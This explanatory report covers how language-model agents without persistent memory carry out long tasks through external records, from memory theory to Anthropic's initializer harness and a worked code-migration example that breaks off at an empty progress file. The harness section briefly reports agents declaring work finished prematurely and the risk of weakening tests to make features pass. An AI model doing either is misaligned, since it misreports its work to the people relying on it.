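# How AI agents without persistent memory carry out long tasks using external storage

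## What a model keeps and loses between calls

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or editing a file. Ordinary software performs the action and passes the result to the model, which proposes the next one. Agents now work for hours or days on a single task, although the model retains nothing from one call to the next. Plans, logs and unfinished work survive because the software saves them to files or other external storage and later gives them back to the model.

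### Weights, tokens and the context window

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose weights are numbers, often billions of them, that developers set by training it on a great deal of text. Training ends before the model goes into use, and the weights do not change while it works. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that developers build around models, describes the weights as a static artifact. To correct one fact, such as the name of a head of state, a developer has to retrain the model, edit it, or patch it with further training, and any of these can disturb its other abilities. An agent that learns during a task that a test needs a certain database running has no practical way to get that fact into the weights within an hour.

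Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an integer that marks its place in the model's vocabulary. The model takes in these integers and produces new ones, which the software turns back into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes this process in detail. One pass from input to response is a call.

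Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account in one call. Both the input and the response count towards this limit. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens count too, according to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Features overview* lists windows of up to one million tokens. Even within the window, models use information in the middle of a long context less reliably than information near its ends, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks.

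In symbols, let *W* stand for the weights and *c* for the tokens in the context. A call draws a response *y* from a probability distribution that depends on these two things alone:

*y* ~ *p*(*y* | *c*, *W*)

No term in the expression refers to an earlier call. Something that happened an hour ago can affect the response only if it is in *c*, because *W* has not changed since then.

### Why a chat seems continuous

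A chatbot's replies can still take account of what went before because the harness sends the earlier conversation to the model again with each new message. A harness is the ordinary program that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and decides what enters its context.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives a worked example of calling a model through an API, the interface that other programs use to reach it. The first request contains only a greeting and comes to 12 input tokens. To ask a follow-up question, the calling program sends the greeting, the model's reply and the new question together, which raises the input to 30 tokens. A developer can also write the earlier reply by hand, as the example does. The model will then continue from words it never produced, with no separate memory to check them against.

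Anthropic's service returns the model's reasoning to the calling program in encrypted blocks, which the program sends back with each later exchange. For certain accounts and models, the service rejects a request if someone has altered the text before such a block. This check does not add to what the model retains between calls.

Agents work in the same way, but more of the text comes from tools than from people. In Bolin's account, each call to the model ends with either a message for the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the input and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls, each of which lengthens the input. Anthropic notes that its coding tool, Claude Code, also loads project instructions,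 saved notes and the names of available tools into the context before the user types anything.

Some services can store the conversation for the harness. OpenAI's interface lets a request refer to a previous response. Codex did not use this option when Bolin wrote in January 2026, mainly so that each request would be self-contained and customers could forbid OpenAI to store their data. Anthropic is testing a similar feature called message threads. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. These features change which computer stores the transcript, but the model still depends on receiving it.

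### The cache of intermediate results

Sending everything again is wasteful, and the waste grows quickly. Suppose that each step adds *k* tokens. The *n*th request then contains *nk* tokens, and the total over all *n* requests is:

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

With 1,000 tokens a step and 100 steps, the harness sends about five million tokens in order to convey 100,000 different ones.

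Providers use a cache to reduce repeated computation. While the model processes its input, it computes intermediate results for every token, which the provider's servers can store temporarily. If the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the servers reuse those results and process only the new tokens. Bolin states that the work of running the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, a change anywhere in the text forces the service to recompute everything after that point, and switching to a different model forces it to recompute everything, even if the text is identical.

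The cache outlasts a call, but it differs from memory because it contains only results that the model can compute again from the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, it lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at extra cost, and each use restarts that period. When the cache expires, the next response is slower and more expensive, but the model loses no information. The cache also can't replace a missing transcript, because the service finds an entry only by matching it against text that the harness sends.

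### What survives a call, a session and a restart

A session is a stretch of work in one context and ends when the harness clears that context. A run is one agent's work on a task and may take many sessions. The store is anything outside the model that outlasts a session and that a later session can read, including files, databases, version history, or the work itself. A record is an item in the store written to guide later work, such as a plan, a task list or a log.

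A restart, unlike the end of a session, happens when the harness itself stops, for instance in a crash, and a new copy of the program takes over. The new copy can recover the context only if the old one had saved the conversation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that once kept the harness, the working files and the log of events in a single container (an isolated environment on a server), so all three were lost if the container failed. Anthropic's engineers moved the log outside the container so that a new harness can fetch it and resume from the last event. (They call this log a "session", which is not the meaning given above.) Claude Code also resumes an interrupted conversation by sending all of it to the model again.

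| | After a call | After the session ends | After the harness restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Text in the context | Reaches the next call only if sent again | Gone from the context | Lost unless the harness saved a transcript |
| Cache | Lasts minutes, or up to an hour, without use | Of use only for input that begins with the same text | Of use only if the same text returns in time |
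| Store | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A saved transcript is part of external storage, so it survives a restart like any other file. It can affect the model's next response only after the harness puts it back into the context.

### Three things called memory

In this field, "memory" can mean three things. The first is what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, such as the grammar of a programming language. The second is the text currently in the context, which Anthropic's *Context windows* calls a "working memory". The third is the contents of the external store, as when developers advertise that their agent remembers a user's preferences from last month. Chen and colleagues sort the research on agent memory into the same three categories.

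In this report, an agent works without persistent memory when no change inside its model outlasts the session. This definition covers only the model, not the whole system, which also includes the harness and the store. Chen and colleagues say a system has "long-term memory" when information available at one step or session remains available at a later one. Most agents that work for days have long-term memory in this sense, even though their models have no persistent memory.

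The cache does not count as such a change, since it adds nothing to the text that produced it. SEAM, which Chen and colleagues describe, is a harder case. It leaves the main model frozen but trains a small additional network on the agent's successful attempts, which stores the experience in that network's weights. If that network counts as part of the model, an agent that uses SEAM has persistent memory and falls outside the definition.

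### The basic loop

An agent without persistent memory can still carry out a long task if its harness repeats a short cycle:

```
repeat until the task is complete:
    records  = read(store)
    context  = build(instructions, records)
    response = model(context)
    result   = act(response)
    write(store, response, result)
```

Only the third line inside the loop involves the model. The others are ordinary software, although the model often chooses what to write and which files to open. In practice, a harness appends each result to the existing context within a session and calls the model again, rather than rebuilding the context from the store for every call. It reads the records mainly at the start of a session or when the model requests one. When the context fills up, the harness either summarises it or clears it and starts again from the records. The loop is simple, but computer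 scientists have proved strong results about what a fixed model can compute with this kind of storage.

Claude Code is a working product that uses this loop. According to Anthropic, the model writes notes for its own later use in a project folder, with an index file called MEMORY.md. At the start of each conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. Anything in the index past that limit stays on disk but does not load. More detailed notes sit in separate files, which the model opens with its usual file tools when it needs them. This is an example of retrieval, the fetching of selected items from the store into the context. Anthropic also warns that the model treats such files as context and may not follow them strictly, so the harness has to enforce any rule that must hold every time.

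### What makes a task long

In this report, a task is long if it takes many steps that depend on one another and those steps produce more text than fits in a single context. A step depends on an earlier one if it can't be done correctly without the earlier result. Translating 500 unrelated letters isn't long in this sense, because an agent can translate each letter without knowing how it translated the others, and it only needs to keep a simple tally. Moving a large program from one database to another may also take 500 steps, but a choice made at step 10 can affect whether step 400 works.

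A long text is different from a long task. An agent that has to find one date in a document of 800,000 tokens has a very long input but may need only one step. Chen and colleagues also distinguish a task's horizon, the number of sequential decisions it requires, from the length of context a model accepts. The two can vary independently. A harness can take a task of many steps through a short context by summarising or discarding text as it goes, though it may lose a detail that a later step needs. A model with a very large context window may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

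Researchers also measure a task's length by the time it would take a person, and then find the longest task an agent can complete at a given success rate. This figure is useful for comparing agents, but it does not show how many of the steps depend on one another or whether the agent needed records to complete them.

### How the practice developed

The main ideas date from 2023. MemGPT treated the context as a computer's fast working memory and an external store as its disk, and moved information between them as an operating system does. Generative Agents kept a time-stamped stream of observations, retrieved entries by recency, importance and relevance, and periodically drew more general conclusions from them. According to Zhou and colleagues, Reflexion had an agent write reflections on its failed attempts and use them in later ones. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, from the same year, put a model in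 a loop with a task queue and persistent memory. By 2025 and 2026, coding agents commonly kept records in plain files, since a project folder and its version history already provided a store. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes importing instruction files written for other companies' coding tools (Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Windsurf and Cline), and Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, a file that several agents share. People write most of these instruction files, so they are better evidence that agents read records than that agents keep their own. Some agents do keep their own. Claude Code takes notes by default when it runs on a user's own machine, and Zhou and colleagues describe how OpenHands, a research system, keeps drafts and working files outside the context so that it can resume after an interruption.

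## How far external storage can replace memory

An agent that forgets its earlier steps can still act on them if it leaves behind something it will see later. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how far such external storage can replace memory, mostly using models much simpler than a language model.

### Why forgetting limits an agent

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, supplies the usual notation. At each step *t* an agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ. Its history *h*ₜ is the list of its observations and actions up to that point. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A memoryless policy π takes account only of the present observation. If two histories *h* and *h*′ both end in the observation *o*, then for every action *a*:

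*P*(*a* | *h*) = π(*a* | *o*) = *P*(*a* | *h*′)

The agent therefore behaves the same way after both histories, even if they call for different actions. For a language model, the context serves as the observation.

Forgetting does no harm when the present observation contains everything the agent needs to choose its next action. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees doesn't need yesterday's temperature. Forgetting leads to mistakes only when situations that look the same require different actions.

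### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give an example in which the loss from forgetting is easy to calculate. A driver plans his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

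Let *p* be the probability that he continues at a junction. It has to be the same at both, since he can't tell them apart. His expected payoff is:

*V*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when he continues with probability *p* = 2/3. He would earn 1 by always continuing and 0 by always exiting, so acting at random recovers a little of the payoff he loses by forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomness can help in this way only when a person may face the same decision twice without knowing it.

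They also rule out any external device that would help the driver keep track. Suppose instead that he can tie a string to the steering wheel. If he reaches a junction and sees no string, he ties one and continues; if he sees a string, he exits. This rule depends only on what he sees at that moment, so it is still memoryless, but he gets home every time and earns 4. If the string falls off before the second junction on one trip in ten, he earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 on average.

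| Driver's plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Always exit | 0 |
| Always continue | 1 |
| Continue with probability 1/2 | 1.25 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Exit only on seeing a mark that vanishes one time in ten | 3.7 |
| Exit only on seeing a mark that never vanishes | 4 |

If the mark survives with probability *r*, the rule earns 1 + 3*r* on average. Even if the mark survives only half the time, the rule earns 2.5, almost twice the best result without a mark.

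The example is famous for a dispute over whether the driver's best plan is still best once he reaches a junction. A driver who follows that plan reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three. At a junction, he should therefore put the probability that it is the first at 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he recalculates with that figure, he finds that he should continue with probability 1/3, not 2/3, although he has learned nothing new. Piccione and Rubinstein consider this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the planning stage and at the junction differ but are not inconsistent. The dispute doesn't affect the value of the best advance plan, 4/3, which is the relevant figure for a developer who fixes an agent's instructions before a run. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older interpretation, by Isbell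 in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose members share interests but act at different times. That interpretation fits an agent whose work passes through many sessions.

### Writing as an action

The driver's string stores a single bit. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) turns the same idea into a general method. The agent observes the contents of a small external memory along with its environment, and its available actions include ones that change that memory.

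The main example is a cart that carries loads from one end of a track to the other. The cart can't detect whether it is loaded, so in the middle of the track it can't tell which way to go. One bit of external storage solves the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and moves right while the bit is set. At the loading point it clears the bit, then moves left until it has delivered the load.

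The method works for any agent with a finite internal memory. Such an agent chooses its action from its observation *o* and memory state *m*, then changes *m* to *m*′. A memoryless agent can keep *m* in the store instead. It observes *o* and *m*, chooses its action by the same rule and writes *m*′. If both agents start with the same *m*, they take the same actions with the same probabilities at every step. A memory with *n* possible states needs log₂ *n* bits of storage, rounded up. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Valenzano and colleagues (2020) state more generally that if the external memory is expressive enough, the best memoryless policy that uses it does as well as the best policy of any kind.

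If each write is a separate action, the agent uses up a step whenever it changes a bit. Peshkin and colleagues also consider letting the agent write and act at once, but with *L* bits this multiplies the number of possible actions by 2^*L*, or 1,024 for ten bits. A language model usually needs an extra tool call to write.

An agent may also fail to find a good policy that exists. Littman had already shown that the search for the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Peshkin and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, on a track with five locations. In 50 runs of 1,000 trials each, both usually learned the shortest solution, which takes nine steps. When the researchers added a second loading point that led to a penalty, VAPS still consistently came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. A language model has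 an easier start than these agents because a developer can tell it in plain words what its notes are for, but it still has to choose what to put in them.

### What a record must contain

The safest choice would be to save the whole transcript, but a transcript grows with every step until it no longer fits in the context. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, set out when something shorter can replace it without loss. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a task in which the agent sees only part of the true situation.) Let *z*ₜ be the record at step *t*. The agent updates it from the previous record, its latest action and the new observation:

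*z*ₜ₊₁ = φ(*z*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ)

The record can stand in for the history if it meets two conditions:

- **It predicts the reward.** For any action, the expected immediate reward given the record is the same as the expected reward given the whole history.
- **It predicts its own next value.** For any action, the probability of each possible next record given the present one is the same as its probability given the whole history.

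When both conditions hold, the best policy based on the record earns as much as the best policy based on the full history. The condition about the next record is included because a summary could predict the present reward perfectly and still omit a detail that matters ten steps later. Statisticians use the term sufficient statistic for a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to a given question.

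Suppose one of a machine's eight components has failed, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and an agent can test them one at a time with a test that is always accurate. The agent's record needs to list only the components it has already cleared. After five tests that find no fault, there are 6,720 possible test sequences but only 56 possible sets of cleared components, and the order doesn't affect what to test next. A record of only the most recent test would not be enough, because the agent might retest components it had already cleared. Sinha and Mahajan likewise give a fixed window of recent observations as a simple case in which the conditions can fail. A harness that keeps only the latest part of a transcript uses this kind of window.

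If the tests sometimes give wrong results, a list of cleared components is no longer enough. The agent can instead keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible situation, here one for each component. A belief state always meets both conditions. To compute it, however, the agent must know exactly how its task behaves, such as how often each test errs. An agent repairing an unfamiliar program lacks this knowledge and usually works from a summary in ordinary language. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the summary as the source of a separate belief, which can differ from the belief that the full history would support.

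A record is also sufficient only for a particular purpose. If a customer later asks in what order the agent ran its tests, the agent can't answer from the list of cleared components.

Researchers who work with language models therefore use looser standards. *FOCUS* (2026) presents a method for compressing an agent's context, which aims to produce a shortened history that predicts the agent's future behaviour about as well as the full one. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) require only that the same agent succeed about as often with the record as with the full history. They consider it unnecessary to preserve behaviour because many tasks have several successful solutions.

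In their system, a short Python program updates the record after every step, and the agent never sees the older text again. To find good programs, the researchers had a language model propose changes and kept the versions that preserved success with less input. They tested these programs on ten families of tasks in two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). The records cut the average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3, so the data don't rule out a small loss. Much of a typical transcript was evidently unnecessary for these tasks. However, each record covered only one attempt at a task, and jobs that last for days may depend on details that are harder to identify in advance.

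### Traces as memory

An agent's surroundings can also preserve information that nobody wrote down, as footprints in snow do. Martin, Mince and colleagues study how much memory such traces can save in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026). They call an observation *o* an artifact of a different observation *o*′ if an agent that observes *o* must have observed *o*′ before. In their example, a reader named Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. Whenever she sees the folded page, she can be certain that she saw it unfolded earlier.

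Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, uses mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Take a history *H* of *m* observations that includes an artifact and the observation it guarantees. Delete the guaranteed observation to get a shorter history *H*′ of *m* − 1 observations. Then:

*I*(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = *I*(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*′)

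The shorter history contains as much information about the next observation as the full one. To prove this, Martin and colleagues split the information in *H* into two parts, where *O*ₜ₋ₖ is the deleted observation:

*I*(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*) = *I*(*O*ₜ₊₁; *H*′) + *I*(*O*ₜ₊₁; *O*ₜ₋ₖ | *H*′)

The last term is the information the deleted observation adds for someone who already knows *H*′. It is zero because *H*′ still contains the artifact, which determines the deleted observation. For example, once Alice sees the fold, she no longer has to remember the unfolded page. If a history contains several artifacts that guarantee different observations, she can drop one observation for each artifact.

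The saving is small because each artifact replaces only an observation that it already implies. The model of Alice's reading also omits the folded corner's position in the book, which is the most useful thing about it. The proof assumes that the artifact determines when the earlier observation took place, as in the published example, where a folded page at step 5 implies an unfolded page at step 2.

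The requirement of certainty excludes many useful traces. The driver's string counts as an artifact even if it falls off on one trip in ten, because a driver who sees it has certainly passed an unmarked junction. Suppose instead that the string never falls off, but on one trip in a hundred an old string is still on the wheel when he sets out. On those trips he takes the first exit and earns 0, so his average is 3.96. This string is worth more than the one that falls off, yet it isn't an artifact, because seeing it no longer guarantees that he has passed a junction. An agent's notes have the same weakness, because the model may mistakenly log a failed test as successful. Martin and colleagues agree that external memory need not provide certainty, but they leave partial information to future work.

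### Three navigation experiments

Martin and colleagues also propose a test for externalized memory in learning agents. They measure an agent's capacity by the number of weights it can adjust, and compare agents of the same design with and without artifacts in their environment. If a smaller agent with artifacts earns at least as much reward as a larger one without them, they conclude that the smaller agent has externalized memory. The difference in capacity is an upper limit on how much memory it has externalized.

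In all three experiments, an agent had to find a hidden goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent could see at most the nine cells around it. It earned one point each time it reached the goal, then started again. The main agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of pixels, with between 16 and 576 weights per action. Martin and colleagues also tested neural networks of several sizes. They repeated each condition 30 times and accepted a difference only if it was significant at the 0.05 level.

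In the first experiment, some agents could see the shortest path to the goal drawn on the grid. The second experiment replaced that path with a slightly longer path, a misleading path that veered away from the goal, a random path, or a set of landmarks such as circles and triangles. In the third, the agent's own movements left a trail that gradually faded. The table gives the average total reward of the linear agents.

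| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Slightly longer path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
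| Own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The shortest path made by far the largest difference. With it, an agent with 16 weights earned more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights and no path. All four alternatives in the second experiment also passed the test for at least one size of linear agent. Martin and colleagues infer that the agents did more than follow paths, since a random path or a set of landmarks doesn't lead to the goal. Some neural networks passed too, but none with the misleading path.

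These results show that visible marks can reduce the capacity an agent needs, but most of the marks were unrelated to the agent's past. The experimenters drew the shortest path, which gave the agent information it had never had. The linear agents' capacity also depended on how much they could see. An agent with 16 weights saw only a square of four by four pixels, so agents with fewer weights had a narrower view as well as less room for learning.

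Of the three, the fading trail is the most like a record of the agent's own work, but the evidence for it is weaker. The agent with 256 weights and a trail earned 7,599 points, while the agent with 400 weights and no trail earned 6,434, so the smaller agent passed the test. Part of that difference comes from the larger agent's unusually low score, since the agent with 256 weights earned 6,842 even without a trail. An agent with 576 weights and no trail earned slightly more than the agent with 256 weights and a trail. Martin and colleagues didn't test neural networks with the fading trail, because the standard kind failed to learn in a setting that kept changing.

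### A slime mould that avoids its own trail

An experiment with slime moulds provides clearer evidence that an organism can use its own trail. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single-celled organism with no brain, leaves a layer of slime wherever it goes. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) gave moulds a choice between two arms of a maze, with the same food at the end of each. When only one arm contained slime, 39 of 40 moulds took the other one. When both arms did, the moulds showed no preference.

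The researchers then placed a U-shaped barrier between the mould and a source of sugar. A mould that moves straight towards the sugar ends up inside the U and has to move away from the food to get out. Within 120 hours, 23 of 24 moulds reached the sugar on a clean surface, but only 8 of 24 did on a surface the researchers had already covered with slime. The moulds on the slime-covered surface spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already explored as those on the clean surface.

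The coating hid each mould's own trail by making every place seem already visited by a mould. Reid and colleagues also checked whether the coating interfered with the moulds' ability to detect sugar. Without the barrier, moulds reached the food about equally fast on coated and uncoated surfaces, and only one in each group failed. The trail therefore seems to help by marking where the mould has been, and it matters most when the direct route fails.

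The slime mould has some internal memory. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, the tubes that make up its body thicken near food, and this change can record the food's location. The experiment therefore shows that a trail can add to a limited internal memory, but not that it can replace it altogether.

### What a fixed model can compute with a store

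A computer's storage allows much more than a slime trail, which holds one fact about each place, because the agent can store any text and rewrite it. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proves that a language model with such storage can in principle carry out any computation without changing its weights.

Without external storage, a language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a context window of *n* tokens can have at most (*V* + 1)ⁿ different contexts. This number is enormous but finite, so a model that always gives the same response to the same context is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Such a machine can't check, for example, whether the brackets match in texts of arbitrary length.

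A Turing machine avoids this limit because it has an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol on the tape, writes a symbol, moves one place left or right, and enters a new state. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other one, and therefore any computer program. Schuurmans used a very small universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, and kept its tape in an external memory. A simple program connected this memory to Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, and repeated the following cycle:

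1. Fetch the instruction for the current state from the memory and insert the symbol at the current place on the tape.
2. Send the resulting text to the model, which completes it with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.
3. Extract these values from the response and save them in the memory.
4. Stop if the next instruction is to halt, and otherwise begin again.

In state A, for example, if the machine reads a 0, it has to write a 0, move right and enter state B. There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state acts the same way on both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model's randomness turned off and confirmed that every response was correct. If each step is correct, then by induction so is every computation made up of these steps.

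He restricted the program between the model and the memory to simple text matching, so that it could not perform the whole computation by itself. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) still considers the need for this program a weakness, and argues that a model can reach the same computational power by generating text, with no added memory. Even then, text that no longer fits in the context window has to be kept somewhere outside it, or the model can again compute only what a finite automaton can.

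The system in the proof would be slow, because each step of the Turing machine takes a full call to the model. At one second a call, a million steps would take more than eleven days, while an ordinary processor performs a million simple operations in a small fraction of a second.

The proof also does not show that the system is reliable. Schuurmans describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some models failed, the prompts needed careful design, and he could not get dependable results from "if, then, else" instructions. His check covers 29 exact prompts, but an agent on a real project meets contexts that nobody can list beforehand, and its errors can accumulate over many steps. The proof also assumes unlimited storage and a correct program, which Schuurmans wrote himself. A table with 29 entries could replace the model, so the computing power comes mainly from the loop and the external storage.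 A language model is useful for long tasks because it can respond sensibly when no one has written the program, and the proof does not cover that ability.

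## Setting up the records before the work begins

Schuurmans's system could follow its instructions from the first step because he had already stored a correct program for it. A user who wants a website built or a program translated usually supplies only a few sentences. Some developers therefore give the first session of a run the separate job of turning the request into records that later sessions can work from.

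### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes such a first session in detail. Anthropic's engineers had asked Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest coding models, to build a copy of the chat website claude.ai from a one-line request. The harness called the model in a loop and used compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a context with a summary so that the session can continue. The model still tried to build the whole site at once and often ran out of context halfway through a feature. It then had to resume from unfinished code with no explanation, and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the site to run. Later in a project, the model sometimes saw that much of the site existed and declared the job done.

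In the new harness, the first session differs from later ones only in its opening prompt. All sessions have the same tools and standing instructions. Anthropic calls the first session the initializer agent and the later ones coding agents. The initializer agent creates a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and the first entry in the project's version history.

The feature list expands the one-line request into more than 200 things that a user of the finished site should be able to do. For example, the entry for the button that starts a new chat has a category, a short description, five steps for testing the button in a browser, and a field named `passes` set to false. Every entry starts out marked as failing. Even if the site looks complete in a later session, the list still shows which features nobody has confirmed.

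Later sessions may change only the `passes` field. If a session could also edit the description or the steps, it could make a feature pass by weakening the test. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), an outside summary of the project, quotes the prompt's warning that it is "unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

The list is in JSON, a strict text format in which every value has a label. After some experiments, Anthropic chose JSON over Markdown, a looser format for notes with headings and bullet points, because the model was less likely to improperly change or overwrite JSON files. Ordinary software can also count the failing entries without calling the model.

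The format makes bad edits less likely but can't prevent them, according to AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Anthropic engineers Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson. A harness can enforce the rule instead. In Bernstein, a tool for running coding agents, an agent may mark a feature as passing only when a check program reports success. Bernstein also stores a hash of the list, a short code computed from its text, so any later change to an entry shows up as a mismatch.

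The first session also creates a progress file, `claude-progress.txt`, which logs what each session did. A script, `init.sh`, starts the website on the agent's own machine, so later sessions don't have to work out how to run it. The version history is kept in Git, a program that saves snapshots of a project's files. Each snapshot, called a commit, has a message that describes the change. The first commit shows which files the initializer added, and later sessions can use Git to undo a change that breaks the site.

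Anthropic reports that this harness reduced the time later sessions wasted on guessing and repairs, but ZenML points out that it published no measurements of the improvement. The evidence is therefore a developer's account of its own product, mostly from building web applications. Anthropic expected some of the lessons to apply to other long tasks, such as scientific research and financial modelling, but had not tested this.

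### How much to decide in advance

Wilson said in the talk that an initializer that lists hundreds of features can force later sessions to carry out bad design decisions in that list.

A later Anthropic harness starts with a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The planner describes what the product should do and its general technical design, but leaves out the details of the code because the engineer who built the harness worried that an early technical error would spread through all later work. When asked for a program for making retro video games, the planner listed 16 features and divided the work into ten stages.

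In this harness, the agents left the finer details until just before each stage. One agent proposed what it would build and how to test it, and a second agent reviewed the proposal. They exchanged files until they agreed on what would count as finished. For the stage that included the level editor, they settled on 27 criteria.

When the engineer ran the harness without the planner, the model started coding immediately and produced an application with fewer features. With the newer Opus 4.6, he could stop dividing the work into stages, but he kept the planner. The agents still shared their work through files, according to AI Engineer. The stronger model needed less detailed direction but still benefited from a written goal.

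Some technical decisions have to come first. If 240 files need to follow the same convention, changing it after the first 100 means going back over those 100.

### A worked example with 240 files

Suppose an agent has to translate a billing program of 240 source files from Java to Kotlin, two programming languages that can run together in one program. Each file takes 12,000 tokens of work, which covers reading the original, writing the translation and testing it. The whole job takes 2,880,000 tokens, more than 14 times the model's context window of 200,000. Instructions and records take up 20,000 tokens of each context. The rest is enough for:

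(200,000 − 20,000) / 12,000 = 15 files a session

240 / 15 = 16 sessions

A set-up session, numbered 0, comes before these 16 and translates nothing. It writes the following records.

The first record covers what the user wants and what the agent must leave alone. In later sessions, the agent can read the code, but it can't see the original request unless someone has saved it.

```
GOAL.md
Translate all 240 Java files in src/ to Kotlin.
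The program must behave exactly as it did before.
Do not change the database or anything in tests/.
Do not add features. Report unrelated bugs; do not fix them.
A file is done when its Kotlin version has replaced the
Java version and its test passes.
The job is finished when all 240 files are done and
the full set of tests passes.
```

The list of parts shows what remains to be done. These are the first three of its 240 entries:

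```
files.json
{"id": 1, "file": "money/Currency.java", "needs": [],
 "test": "CurrencyTest", "done": false}
{"id": 2, "file": "money/Amount.java", "needs": [1],
 "test": "AmountTest", "done": false}
{"id": 3, "file": "customer/Address.java", "needs": [],
 "test": "AddressTest", "done": false}
```

The `needs` field lists the files each file depends on, so that a session can translate those first. Only the `done` field may change, and only after the Kotlin version has replaced the Java one and the test passes. A passing test alone isn't enough, because every test already passes on the Java original.

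The log of decisions explains why the work follows certain conventions:

```
decisions.md
D1. Keep the names of all public functions.
    Reason: Java files not yet translated still call them.
    Rejected: switching to Kotlin-style names now.
D2. Mark a value as possibly missing unless the Java code
    rules it out.
    Reason: a wrong guess the other way can crash the program.
    Rejected: treating every value as present.
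```

Without the reasons, an agent in a later session couldn't tell when a decision no longer applies. The reason for D1, for instance, stops being valid once the last Java file is gone. A progress-file template from Panaversity, a teaching site, likewise has fields for each decision's rationale, the session in which it was made and the alternatives considered.

The log of failed attempts tells a session what not to try again. It already has one entry from the set-up session:

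```
failed.md
F1. Tried: running an automatic converter on all files at once.
    Result: 1,312 errors. Restored the original files.
    Retry only on single files.
```

Prabaker recommends a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bug turned up, what fix it applied and whether the fix worked. This log is important because an agent usually undoes a failed attempt, and the next session then can't learn about it from the current files.

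A short script contains the commands for testing the program. With the name of a test, it runs that test alone; without one, it runs them all. (Gradle, which the script calls, is a common tool for compiling and testing Java and Kotlin programs.)

```
check.sh
if [ -n "$1" ]; then
    ./gradlew test --tests "$1"
else
    ./gradlew test
fi
```

The set-up session runs this script before anyone changes the program and saves the result in its handover note, the record a session leaves so that the next can continue:

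```
progress.md
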